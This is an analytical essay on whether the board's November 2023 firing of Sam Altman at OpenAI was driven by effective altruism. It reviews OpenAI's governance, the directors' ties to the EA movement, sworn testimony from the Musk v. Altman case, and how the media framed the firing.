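# Was the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman an effective altruist coup?

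## The firing, the return and the board that had the power to decide

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The directors had given almost no reasons, and many commentators attributed the firing to effective altruist or AI safety beliefs (the EA reading). Two of the four directors had ties to the effective altruism movement. The directors have mostly said they acted because they believed Altman was not honest with them (the candor reading). A third explanation, the governance reading, emphasizes a breakdown of trust that an inexperienced board handled badly. These explanations can overlap, since a director might distrust Altman and also think the distrust mattered more than usual because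 of her beliefs about AI.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members work on global poverty or the treatment of farm animals, while others give priority to risks from advanced AI. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many effective altruists work on AI safety, but many people in AI safety have no connection to the movement. Worry about extinction was also not a fringe view at OpenAI in 2023. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, points out that Altman and senior colleagues signed a public statement that year saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So a director's concern about AI safety does not by itself make them an effective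 altruist.

The movement's name had become a liability a year earlier, in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's best-known adherents and largest donors. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before the OpenAI board fired Altman. Critics had spent the year since the collapse presenting EA as a philosophy that excuses reckless conduct in the name of a greater good, so calling the directors effective altruists was itself an accusation.

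### Who controlled OpenAI

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Building such systems turned out to cost more than donors would give. So in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but would stay under the control of the nonprofit's board. Under this "capped-profit" arrangement, investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also agreed in writing that the company's obligation to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".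 Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI repeated these terms to investors in the year of the firing. The April 2023 company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), one of the companies in the OpenAI group, opens with a notice warning members that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. The following month, Altman described the arrangement to Congress as a strength. He testified that each director had to act to further the mission and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

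In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. At OpenAI, only the directors could do that. Bylaws dating from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove members by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could step in to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, count only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians of a mission sharply at odds with profit override their investors: OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They add that OpenAI never exactly chose this arrangement, which came about because the company started as a charity.

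On 17 November, OpenAI's board, later known as the prior board, had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman.

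The board shrank from nine members to six during 2023, when the investor Reid Hoffman, the Neuralink executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left. This mattered because four votes were just enough for a majority on a board of six but would have been one short on a board of nine.

The directors' legal power had a practical limit because OpenAI depended on outside money. Microsoft had put in $13 billion, but the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted that the board did not have to give it any say in how the company was run. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, whom Fortune (2023) quoted during the crisis, thought Microsoft had implicit control anyway. He argued that the directors could go on running OpenAI for as long as they liked, but that there would be little point if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft. Microsoft also supplied the computing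 power for OpenAI's models and could in principle withhold it.

A new structure took effect at OpenAI in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) still appoints the for-profit company's directors and can replace them, but investors hold conventional stock.

### Five days in November

Around noon in San Francisco on the Friday, the directors told Altman over a video call that he was fired. Brockman, though he chaired the board, had not known about the meeting beforehand. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision publicly the same day. It said that after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job, and that it no longer had confidence in him. Much of the later argument is about the phrase "not consistently candid".

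The only reason the directors gave in the announcement was a lack of candor, and they offered no example of it then or in the days that followed. The announcement contained no complaint about safety and didn't mention any model or product. It did restate OpenAI's mission and say that new leadership was necessary, which a reader who already suspected a dispute over the dangers of AI could take as a hint. Anyone who believes the firing was an effective altruist coup has to argue that the directors left out their real reason.

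The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chair but said he would stay on as an employee. That evening he posted the message he had sent to staff, which Gizmodo (2023) reproduced: "based on today's news, I quit." SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three senior researchers left the same day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

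Investors learned of the firing when everyone else did. One told Fortune (2023), on condition of anonymity, that the board had not kept investors informed. They had no vote, but according to Fortune (2023) they could apply public and private pressure, refuse further funding and, in Microsoft's case, use computing power as leverage. Over the weekend Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Thrive was leading a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put that sale at risk. By Saturday reporters were hearing that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman come back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

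On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, whom the board had chosen two days earlier to replace Altman, was now working to bring him back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became the company's third leader in three days.

Microsoft responded on Monday by announcing that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and it offered jobs to all 770 OpenAI employees. The offer was a serious threat because Microsoft also held an exclusive license to much of OpenAI's technology, as Newsday (2023) explained. If the staff had joined as well, Microsoft would have had most of what made OpenAI worth controlling.

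The same day, employees circulated a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down, and 745 of the 770 signed it, nearly 97 percent. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier, was among them, and he publicly said he regretted his part in the firing: "I never intended to harm OpenAI." According to Fortune (2026), he testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His case is a reason not to read too much into the number of signatures. The letter shows beyond doubt that the board had lost the staff's support, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Altman had been honest with the directors, because most employees had no way to check and those who held equity stood to lose money if the company fell apart.

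Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman came back too, but neither regained a board seat at that point. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman accepted an investigation into the events, and in December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

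### Sworn evidence from another dispute

For nearly two years the public knew the directors' reasons mainly from interviews, leaks and a short summary of the WilmerHale review. Far more came out through a lawsuit by Musk that was not about the firing. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 after a struggle over control, and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then brought the federal case now known as *Musk v. Altman* that August. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He alleged breach of charitable trust, aided by Microsoft, and unjust enrichment. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit company and make the defendants hand as much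 as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

None of these claims directly concerned the firing, but Musk's lawyers raised it because it bore on whether a jury should believe Altman. During 2025, they and the other parties took depositions (sworn testimony given out of court) from most of the people involved, including Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of those depositions, according to Techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland in April and May 2026, and several of the same people testified again, in person or by video.

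This is the best evidence available on the directors' motives, since the witnesses spoke under oath and faced questions from opposing lawyers. But it is probably fuller on whether Altman lied than on what his directors believed about the future of AI. Musk's side wanted to damage Altman's credibility, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* observed that the testimony kept returning to the two men's management styles and trustworthiness. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also told the lawyers that existential risk from AI was outside the scope of the trial. Finding a lot of testimony about Altman's honesty and little about the directors' views on AI is therefore weaker support for the candor reading than it seems.

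Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the case. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said substantial evidence supported the finding.

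The verdict settled nothing about the firing, although OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that it was a substantive decision and not a technical one. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they never ruled on whether anyone had betrayed the mission or whether Altman had misled his board. OpenAI's defense was that any harm to Musk had occurred before certain cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the three counts. The latest of these is fifteen months before the board fired Altman, so jurors could accept the defense in full without forming any opinion on the hours of testimony they had heard about November 2023.

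Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A win could revive his claims about the charity, but a jury could rule on them without deciding why the four directors fired Altman or whether they were right to.

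## The directors' ties to effective altruism and AI safety

After the firing, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'" (Fortune, 2023). The label fits some of the four directors much better than others. Toner had worked for an effective altruist foundation, and McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Sutskever worried a great deal about the dangers of AI, but nobody has documented a link between him and the movement. D'Angelo's only known connection is a business tie to the movement's largest funder.

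A "tie" to effective altruism can mean different things. People who work at an EA organization usually share at least some of its priorities. A seat on an EA charity's board suggests more trust, because board members are legally responsible for the charity's money. Working for an employer that accepts EA funding means less, since universities and think tanks take grants from many funders whose outlook their staff don't share. Calling oneself an effective altruist is a poor guide in this case, though it looks like the most direct evidence. Worry about AI risk, which Altman had also voiced, is not a tie to the movement.

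### How an effective altruist foundation got a seat

In 2017, OpenAI was a small nonprofit looking for money. It asked Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned foundation (since renamed) funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, about funding for safety research. The foundation proposed a larger grant of $30 million over three years for general support, not far short of the roughly $38 million Musk gave. Under the proposal, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

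Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money, above all from the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". The best-established fact behind the EA reading is that a foundation aligned with the movement set out to influence OpenAI from inside its boardroom.

It did so openly, though, and its stated plans were mild. OpenAI's staff reviewed the foundation's explanation before it went online. Karnofsky intended to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. The foundation also hoped to connect OpenAI with other groups worried about AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded. It mentioned no plan to restrain or replace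 OpenAI's management. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", so if sharing Open Philanthropy's values made someone an effective altruist, they would have been effective altruists. The two organizations had disagreed earlier about whether spreading AI technology widely would make the world safer, but by 2017 the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, gave up his board seat to avoid a conflict of interest, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. People later cited this family connection in arguments about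 the directors' loyalty.

Karnofsky invited Toner to take his place, and she joined the board in September 2021. People often call hers the Open Philanthropy seat. The name fits the seat's history, but it is a doubtful description of her position. The grant's three years had already passed, and the foundation did not mention a right to choose Karnofsky's successor when it explained the grant. Toner had left Open Philanthropy more than two years before she joined the board. Under OpenAI's bylaws, the decision to admit her belonged to the existing directors.

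OpenAI's leaders knew Helen Toner's background when she joined the board, and they welcomed her concern about safety. OpenAI (2021) mentioned her time at Open Philanthropy when it announced the appointment, along with a recent paper in which she had called for better ways of testing AI models and for sharing information about AI accidents. Brockman said he valued her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". Altman praised her "emphasis on safety, which is critical for our efforts and mission".

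### Helen Toner

Of the four, Toner has the longest record in the movement. She came across effective altruism as a student in Melbourne, then worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded, and with Open Philanthropy. In 2017 she recommended some of the foundation's AI policy grants, including $1.5 million for UCLA's law school. She spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing, studying Chinese and working as a research affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. In January 2019 she became director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which was just starting up.

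Toner's second tie is through CSET, which Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned funder, paid to create with a grant of $55 million over five years. Toner worked there throughout her time on OpenAI's board, which was a part-time, unpaid role. Much of the CSET work she described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice, concerns competition between the United States and China. It doesn't look much like a campaign to stop dangerous AI. One recent project went through nearly 3,000 Chinese military tenders to find out which companies and universities supply the army with AI. CSET's best-known influence was on American controls over exports of chipmaking equipment. A funder worried about AI might well want that research done, but plenty of people in Washington might want it for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

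In 2014, Toner wrote *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, a short essay that became well known among the movement's members. She argued that feminism and secularism each answer a question, while effective altruism only asks one: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" The movement's favorite causes, such as reducing extreme poverty, were "best guesses, not core ideas". She advised members to avoid calling themselves effective altruists, partly because the phrase sounds like a boast. She could imagine no longer agreeing with the people who identified with the movement, but she could not imagine ceasing to ask the question.

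Toner's essay is plainly the work of an insider. She writes "we" and wants the movement to do well, so it would be odd to treat her as someone who merely once had a job at a foundation. But the commitment she describes has no fixed content, and it doesn't show what she would do about a chief executive. The essay also shows why self-identification is an unreliable test. Some of the most committed people in the movement avoid the label on principle, while others who use it have little to do with AI safety. Lawrence Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, has said that he believes in effective altruism.

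More recent evidence suggests that Toner's views differ somewhat from the most common ones in AI safety. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 25 September 2025, she referred to the AI safety community as "they", as someone in Washington might, and described the expectation that AGI will arrive soon and go badly as "a relatively insular set of beliefs still". She opposed trying to stop powerful models from spreading, because she thought enforcing that would take authoritarian oversight, and she warned against concentrating AI development in a few hands for the sake of safety. These are considered positions, but she stated them nearly two years after the firing, so they are only a rough guide to what she thought in November 2023.

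Toner told Wiblin that a different part of her background did a lot to make the decision possible. She said she was the only director with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. Her colleagues in Washington would still respect her work whatever Silicon Valley thought of her, so her career was at less risk than those of people who depended on the technology industry. If she is right, CSET affected the outcome mainly by giving her a career outside that industry. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require a shared ideology, although Open Philanthropy's money had helped build that career.

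### Tasha McCauley

McCauley joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), almost three years before Toner and while Karnofsky was still a director. It isn't clear who proposed her. The page *Tasha McCauley* reproduces a passage by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog *Astral Codex Ten* has many effective altruist readers, in which he wrote that he wasn't sure how she got her seat. There is evidence that Open Philanthropy placed Karnofsky on the board, and less direct evidence that it placed Toner, but the claim that it placed both women lacks support in McCauley's case.

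McCauley's tie was stronger than Toner's in one respect, because she was helping to govern part of the movement when the board fired Altman, while Toner's job at Open Philanthropy had ended years earlier. McCauley was a director of Effective Ventures in the United Kingdom, the charity that housed several of the movement's central organizations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy gave Effective Ventures more than $11 million in 2022, according to Understanding AI.

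Much less is known about what McCauley believed. She has written no equivalent of Toner's essay, and the early profiles inferred her views from her positions. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said only that she and Toner had both "worked in the effective altruism movement". McCauley spent most of her career in technology, where she ran GeoSim Systems and co-founded a robotics company, Fellow Robots. She was also an adjunct at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

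As of 2026, GovAI also lists both Toner and McCauley on its board. The institute grew out of the Oxford center where Toner was an affiliate in 2018. The 2026 listing doesn't show when their overlap began, but it was probably before the firing, because GovAI's entry in LittleSis, a database of connections among influential people, names both women and still describes Toner as a director of OpenAI. They therefore very likely knew each other outside OpenAI's board. The LittleSis entry also lists Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism among GovAI's donors.

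### Sutskever, D'Angelo and Shear

Sutskever was at least as worried about AI as either of them. The Atlantic, quoted at the time by Understanding AI, reported that the rapid progress of OpenAI's models had made him more confident that AGI would come soon, and so more focused on preventing its dangers. In July 2023 he became co-leader of a new OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Platformer wrote that he was reportedly infuriated that November when OpenAI released customizable chatbots, a step toward AI agents.

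None of this connects him to effective altruism. He came to AI risk as one of the researchers who built the technology, and there is no record of his working for an EA organization, sitting on an EA board or calling himself an effective altruist. In his October 2025 deposition, he seems like an outsider to the movement. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he recalled Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, he said he had "vague knowledge of that". He also testified that he had not dealt with Toner very often in 2023 before they began discussing Altman's management, and he gave much the same answer about McCauley. A witness may have reasons to play down such links, but this account gave him little obvious advantage, and no other evidence contradicts it.

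D'Angelo's possible tie to effective altruism is through Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. The two men worked together in Facebook's early years, when D'Angelo was for a time its chief technology officer, and D'Angelo later joined the board of Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded. This long business relationship suggests that D'Angelo had heard of effective altruism, but little more, since early Facebook colleagues have gone on to hold a wide range of opinions about AI. Alexander observed that D'Angelo "has never explicitly identified with EA or the AI risk movement", though he thought D'Angelo had sided with the effective altruists in this dispute. However, using D'Angelo's vote as evidence of a tie is circular if the tie is supposed to explain the vote.

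The board appointed Emmett Shear, who was not a director, as interim chief executive that Sunday, and many people thought the choice confirmed its motive for the firing. Shear had talked publicly about AI risk for months. On a podcast in mid-2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5 and 50 percent, and that September he wrote on X that he favored slowing AI development sharply but not stopping it. He had no documented position in an EA organization. His views could at most suggest what the directors wanted in a successor, and even that is uncertain. Their first choice as interim leader was Murati, who already ran OpenAI's product work, and Shear said publicly that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

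| Person | Tie | Period | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy; OpenAI director under its grant | 2017 to 2021 | Leadership of an EA-aligned funder |
| Toner | Staff of Open Philanthropy | Before 2019 | Employment by an EA organization |
| Toner | Essay on the nature of effective altruism | 2014 | Writing as a member, while advising against the label |
| Toner | CSET, launched with $55 million from Open Philanthropy | From January 2019 | EA funding of an employer |
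| McCauley | Board of Effective Ventures UK | In office in November 2023 | Seat on an EA board |
| Toner and McCauley | GovAI | Probably before November 2023; both on its board in 2026 | Roles at an institute with EA donors |
| Sutskever | None documented | Strong public concern by 2023 | Concern about AI risk only |
| D'Angelo | Facebook and Asana, with Moskovitz | From the mid-2000s | Business acquaintance |
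| Shear | None documented | Public statements in 2023 | Concern about AI risk only |

### What the ties are evidence of

The ties make it likely that Toner and McCauley took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously and had friends and colleagues who did too. A director who thinks AGI could be disastrous has more reason to care whether the company's chief executive tells her the truth. But OpenAI's mission required its directors to care about this anyway, and Sutskever became similarly concerned independently of effective altruism.

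It would also have been hard in 2021 to find an independent director with expertise in AI safety who had no link to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had become a major funder of research on AI risk and AI policy. It had launched CSET, it supported the Future of Humanity Institute, and Understanding AI described people with ties to it holding AI policy jobs across the US government. A company looking for such a director was therefore likely to find someone the foundation had employed or funded. Toner's background is what one would expect from an ordinary search, so it is weak evidence of anything more deliberate.

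A coup in the movement's name would require an agreement among the directors, or with people outside the board, to remove Altman for effective altruist ends. Job histories can't establish that. Understanding AI, writing three days after the firing, assumed that all four directors believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI, but it cited EA affiliations for only two of them, who could not form a majority. The movement's members didn't seem to know of a plan either. They spent the weekend on their main online forum guessing at the board's reasons, and one of them begged anyone who knew Toner or McCauley to ask them to reconsider. This doesn't rule out a private understanding among a few people, but it is evidence against the movement acting together.

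Even a director who reasoned entirely as Open Philanthropy had in 2017 might not have voted to fire Altman. The foundation had paid for access because it thought the best way to reduce the risks from AI was to stay close to the organizations building the most advanced systems. By that reasoning, a seat on OpenAI's board was very valuable, and fighting a popular chief executive risked losing it.

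## The case that effective altruism caused the firing

The people who blamed effective altruism in November 2023 pointed to the firing itself as well as the directors' job histories. Four directors had removed the best-known chief executive in AI without warning, put an $86 billion share sale at risk, and refused to say what he had done. Something evidently mattered more to them than the company's success. Two of them had ties to a movement known for worrying that AI might wipe out humanity, and many onlookers thought that was enough to explain the firing.

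### The argument

Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to care how fast a company builds it. The day after the firing, The New York Times reported that Toner and McCauley had ties to a community deeply worried about this danger. The article, which Deccan Herald reprinted, added that Sutskever was "increasingly aligned with those beliefs".

Meanwhile, Altman was speeding up. He had just presented new products at a developer conference. He was also trying to raise tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for an AI chip company to compete with Nvidia, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2023). He was seeking billions more from SoftBank for a hardware venture with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. A director who wanted AI to develop slowly would have especially disliked the chip plan, because more chips would let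 companies build AI faster. Platformer said the plan plainly conflicted with a mission of cautious development.

The board had also made no accusation against Altman that outsiders could check. On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to any problem with OpenAI's finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. That seemed far too minor a reason to fire him. The directors' beliefs about AI seemed to explain the decision better, since anyone choosing between human survival and a company's valuation would give up the valuation.

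Toner's reply to Altman's executives fits this argument better than anything else that came out at the time. When they told the directors over the weekend that the company might collapse, she said, "That would actually be consistent with the mission," according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog's running collection of coverage. The employees' letter had already attributed the idea to the board. Most directors would consider their company's collapse a failure by definition, so people understandably took the remark as proof that an ideology was at work.

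However, OpenAI had told its investors much the same thing for years. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in the same collection, wrote that the board was "in fact doing its job". He argued that if the directors believed Altman was not building AI for humanity's benefit, they had the power to fire him, and they used it. Toner's remark shows that she took the mission literally, as any conscientious director of a charity with that mission might well do, whether or not they were an effective altruist.

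The weakest step in the argument is inferring that there was no misconduct from the lack of public evidence of it. The board had cited a lack of candor, and outsiders could hardly check what Altman had told his directors in private. Lightcap's memo is also weak support for the EA reading, because he was not a director and he ruled out safety as a reason in the same sentence as malfeasance. Shear went further on the night he took over, writing that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that".

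A defender of the EA reading can answer that both men denied only a narrow claim. A dispute over how quickly to build AGI need not involve any specific safety practice, and a director's general outlook could still have made her less patient with Altman. This is fair, but it leaves only a claim about how the directors' outlook affected their judgment, which is harder to test than a claim about a quarrel over a product.

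The timing is also hard to explain. McCauley had been a director for five years and Toner for two, and the board had not fired Altman after ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. If fear of fast progress was the cause, something must have changed by November. The change could have been the developer conference, the chip plan or the shrinking of the board, which made a majority easier to reach.

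### How the explanation spread

OpenAI's board was being linked to effective altruism before the firing. The technology site VentureBeat had asked OpenAI about its directors' ties to the movement, and a spokesperson replied, "None of our board members are effective altruists". Fanatical Futurist (2023) gives a longer version of the reply, which said that the outside directors' dealings with the EA community concerned AI safety or consisted of offering "the perspective of someone not closely involved". Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, published while Altman was still in charge, mocked the denial by describing the directors as people "who are definitely not Effective Altruists". It pointed to McCauley's seat at Effective Ventures and to a post by Toner on an effective altruism website.

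The first report of a safety dispute came about seven hours after the directors' call with Altman. A list of briefings on The Information, a technology news site, shows the headline "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman" at 7:13 p.m. Pacific time on 17 November. The full story, by Jon Victor and three colleagues, described arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, but did not say that the board had fired Altman over them.

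The same story shows that employees were the first to use the word "coup". At a staff meeting that afternoon, at least two of them asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". He said it was not, and described it as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". Some employees took the exchange to mean that he thought Altman was putting products ahead of safety. Their inference was part of the early evidence for a safety motive.

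Late that night Ron Conway, a prominent angel investor, called the firing "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", when Apple's board pushed out Steve Jobs. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) quoted him on Saturday and described "one leading early theory", that the firing came from tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial success. In this theory, the tension overlapped with a wider quarrel between "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, and "doomers", who fear it could destroy humanity. Lichtenberg and Ivanova wrote only that it was "possible" that idealistic directors had fired Altman for straying from the mission.

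Other newspapers gave similar accounts that weekend. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, described disagreements over safety, speed and commercialization. *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023), in the Washington Post, said that some employees saw Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of the mission. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* (The Economist, 2023) described the two sides as "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, and "boomers", who played down the danger.

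The most specific of these reports were about Sutskever. Three sources told the New York Times that he was increasingly worried that OpenAI's technology could be dangerous and that Altman wasn't giving this enough attention. Two of them also said he resented losing influence at the company, a motive unrelated to AI risk. Sutskever had no documented link to effective altruism. Toner and McCauley did, but the early reports contained much less about what they had objected to. The EA reading combined one director's reported motive with two other directors' affiliations, and although it may have been correct, nobody had yet shown that it was.

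By Monday 20 November, effective altruism was in the headlines. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023), a Fortune column, began by noting that for the second November in a row, a celebrated startup run by a man named Sam had imploded. Roberts quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) Armstrong's "if" left open whether it was such a coup, and Roberts admitted that it was "hard to know for sure" how much effective altruism had contributed. He was more confident that the affair would make the movement less popular.

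Forbes' *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, published the same day, suggested that the "real story" might be the directors' concern about AI safety, and traced that concern to the movement's influence in Silicon Valley. Khosla's attack on the board's "religion" also appeared that Monday, in an op-ed in The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Khosla, who called himself OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote that the directors' misapplied beliefs could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

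The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) followed within a day or so, after Sutskever's apology but before Altman's return. It treated the question as settled, arguing that since there had been no misconduct, the firing was about ideology. As evidence, it quoted Lightcap's statement that the decision was not a response to malfeasance, but it left out the part of the sentence that ruled out safety as a reason.

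The most prominent version of this case appeared in The Wall Street Journal on 22 November, in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). The full headline said the belief had "fueled the blowup at OpenAI". Two days later, a library database listed the article under a title that named effective altruism. According to the database's abstract, the movement had divided employees and executives at several AI companies, and OpenAI was "formed on the principles of effective altruism". This overstates the movement's role in OpenAI's origins. The founders shared some of its fears, but Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year after they started the company.

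The Journal also reported that Altman himself thought people "overly concerned with safety and influenced by effective altruism" had taken over the board, according to a passage that a reader quoted under Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*. Altman knew the directors far better than any columnist did, so his opinion deserves some weight. But it was also convenient for him, because the alternative was that they had fired him for being dishonest.

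Reuters then reported, citing two sources, that researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity, connected with a project called Q*. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a survey of the press coverage, noted that several sources had cast doubt on the Reuters account. It also described Toner as "seen as a leading figure" in effective altruism, which overstated her role, since she had left her last job at an EA foundation almost five years earlier.

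By mid-December, the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists had become standard background. Robison (2023), writing in Fortune on 12 December about Khosla's views on AI, presented the two groups as rival factions in Silicon Valley. In January, Fortune (2024) called FTX and OpenAI two of effective altruism's "corporate champions" and discussed their governance failures together, taking for granted a link that Roberts had hedged about six weeks earlier.

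### A plot, a worldview or a lack of business sense

People who blamed effective altruism made three different claims. Some described an organized plot to seize OpenAI. Others meant that the directors shared a worldview that shaped their judgment, and a third group thought the directors were unworldly idealists who did not understand business. Commentators often shifted between the first two claims, although showing a plot requires very different evidence from showing a shared worldview.

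The Daily Beast came closest to alleging a plot. It wrote that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI" and described the firing as the exile of heretics. Its evidence consisted of biographies, alarming posts by Shear, and a report from The Atlantic that Sutskever had once burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human aims. It said all the remaining directors had "tacit and explicit links" to the movement, but it never mentioned D'Angelo. Without his vote, the supposed plotters had three votes on a board of six, one short of a majority.

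In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published in the online magazine Spiked on 26 November, Orlowski (2023) described an "attempted coup" by a board "committed only to serving the EA cult". Orlowski wrote that the directors could destroy the company if it strayed from EA's principles. But OpenAI's documents bound the directors to OpenAI's mission and don't mention effective altruism. Neither Orlowski nor The Daily Beast reported a meeting, message or source showing that the directors coordinated with the movement.

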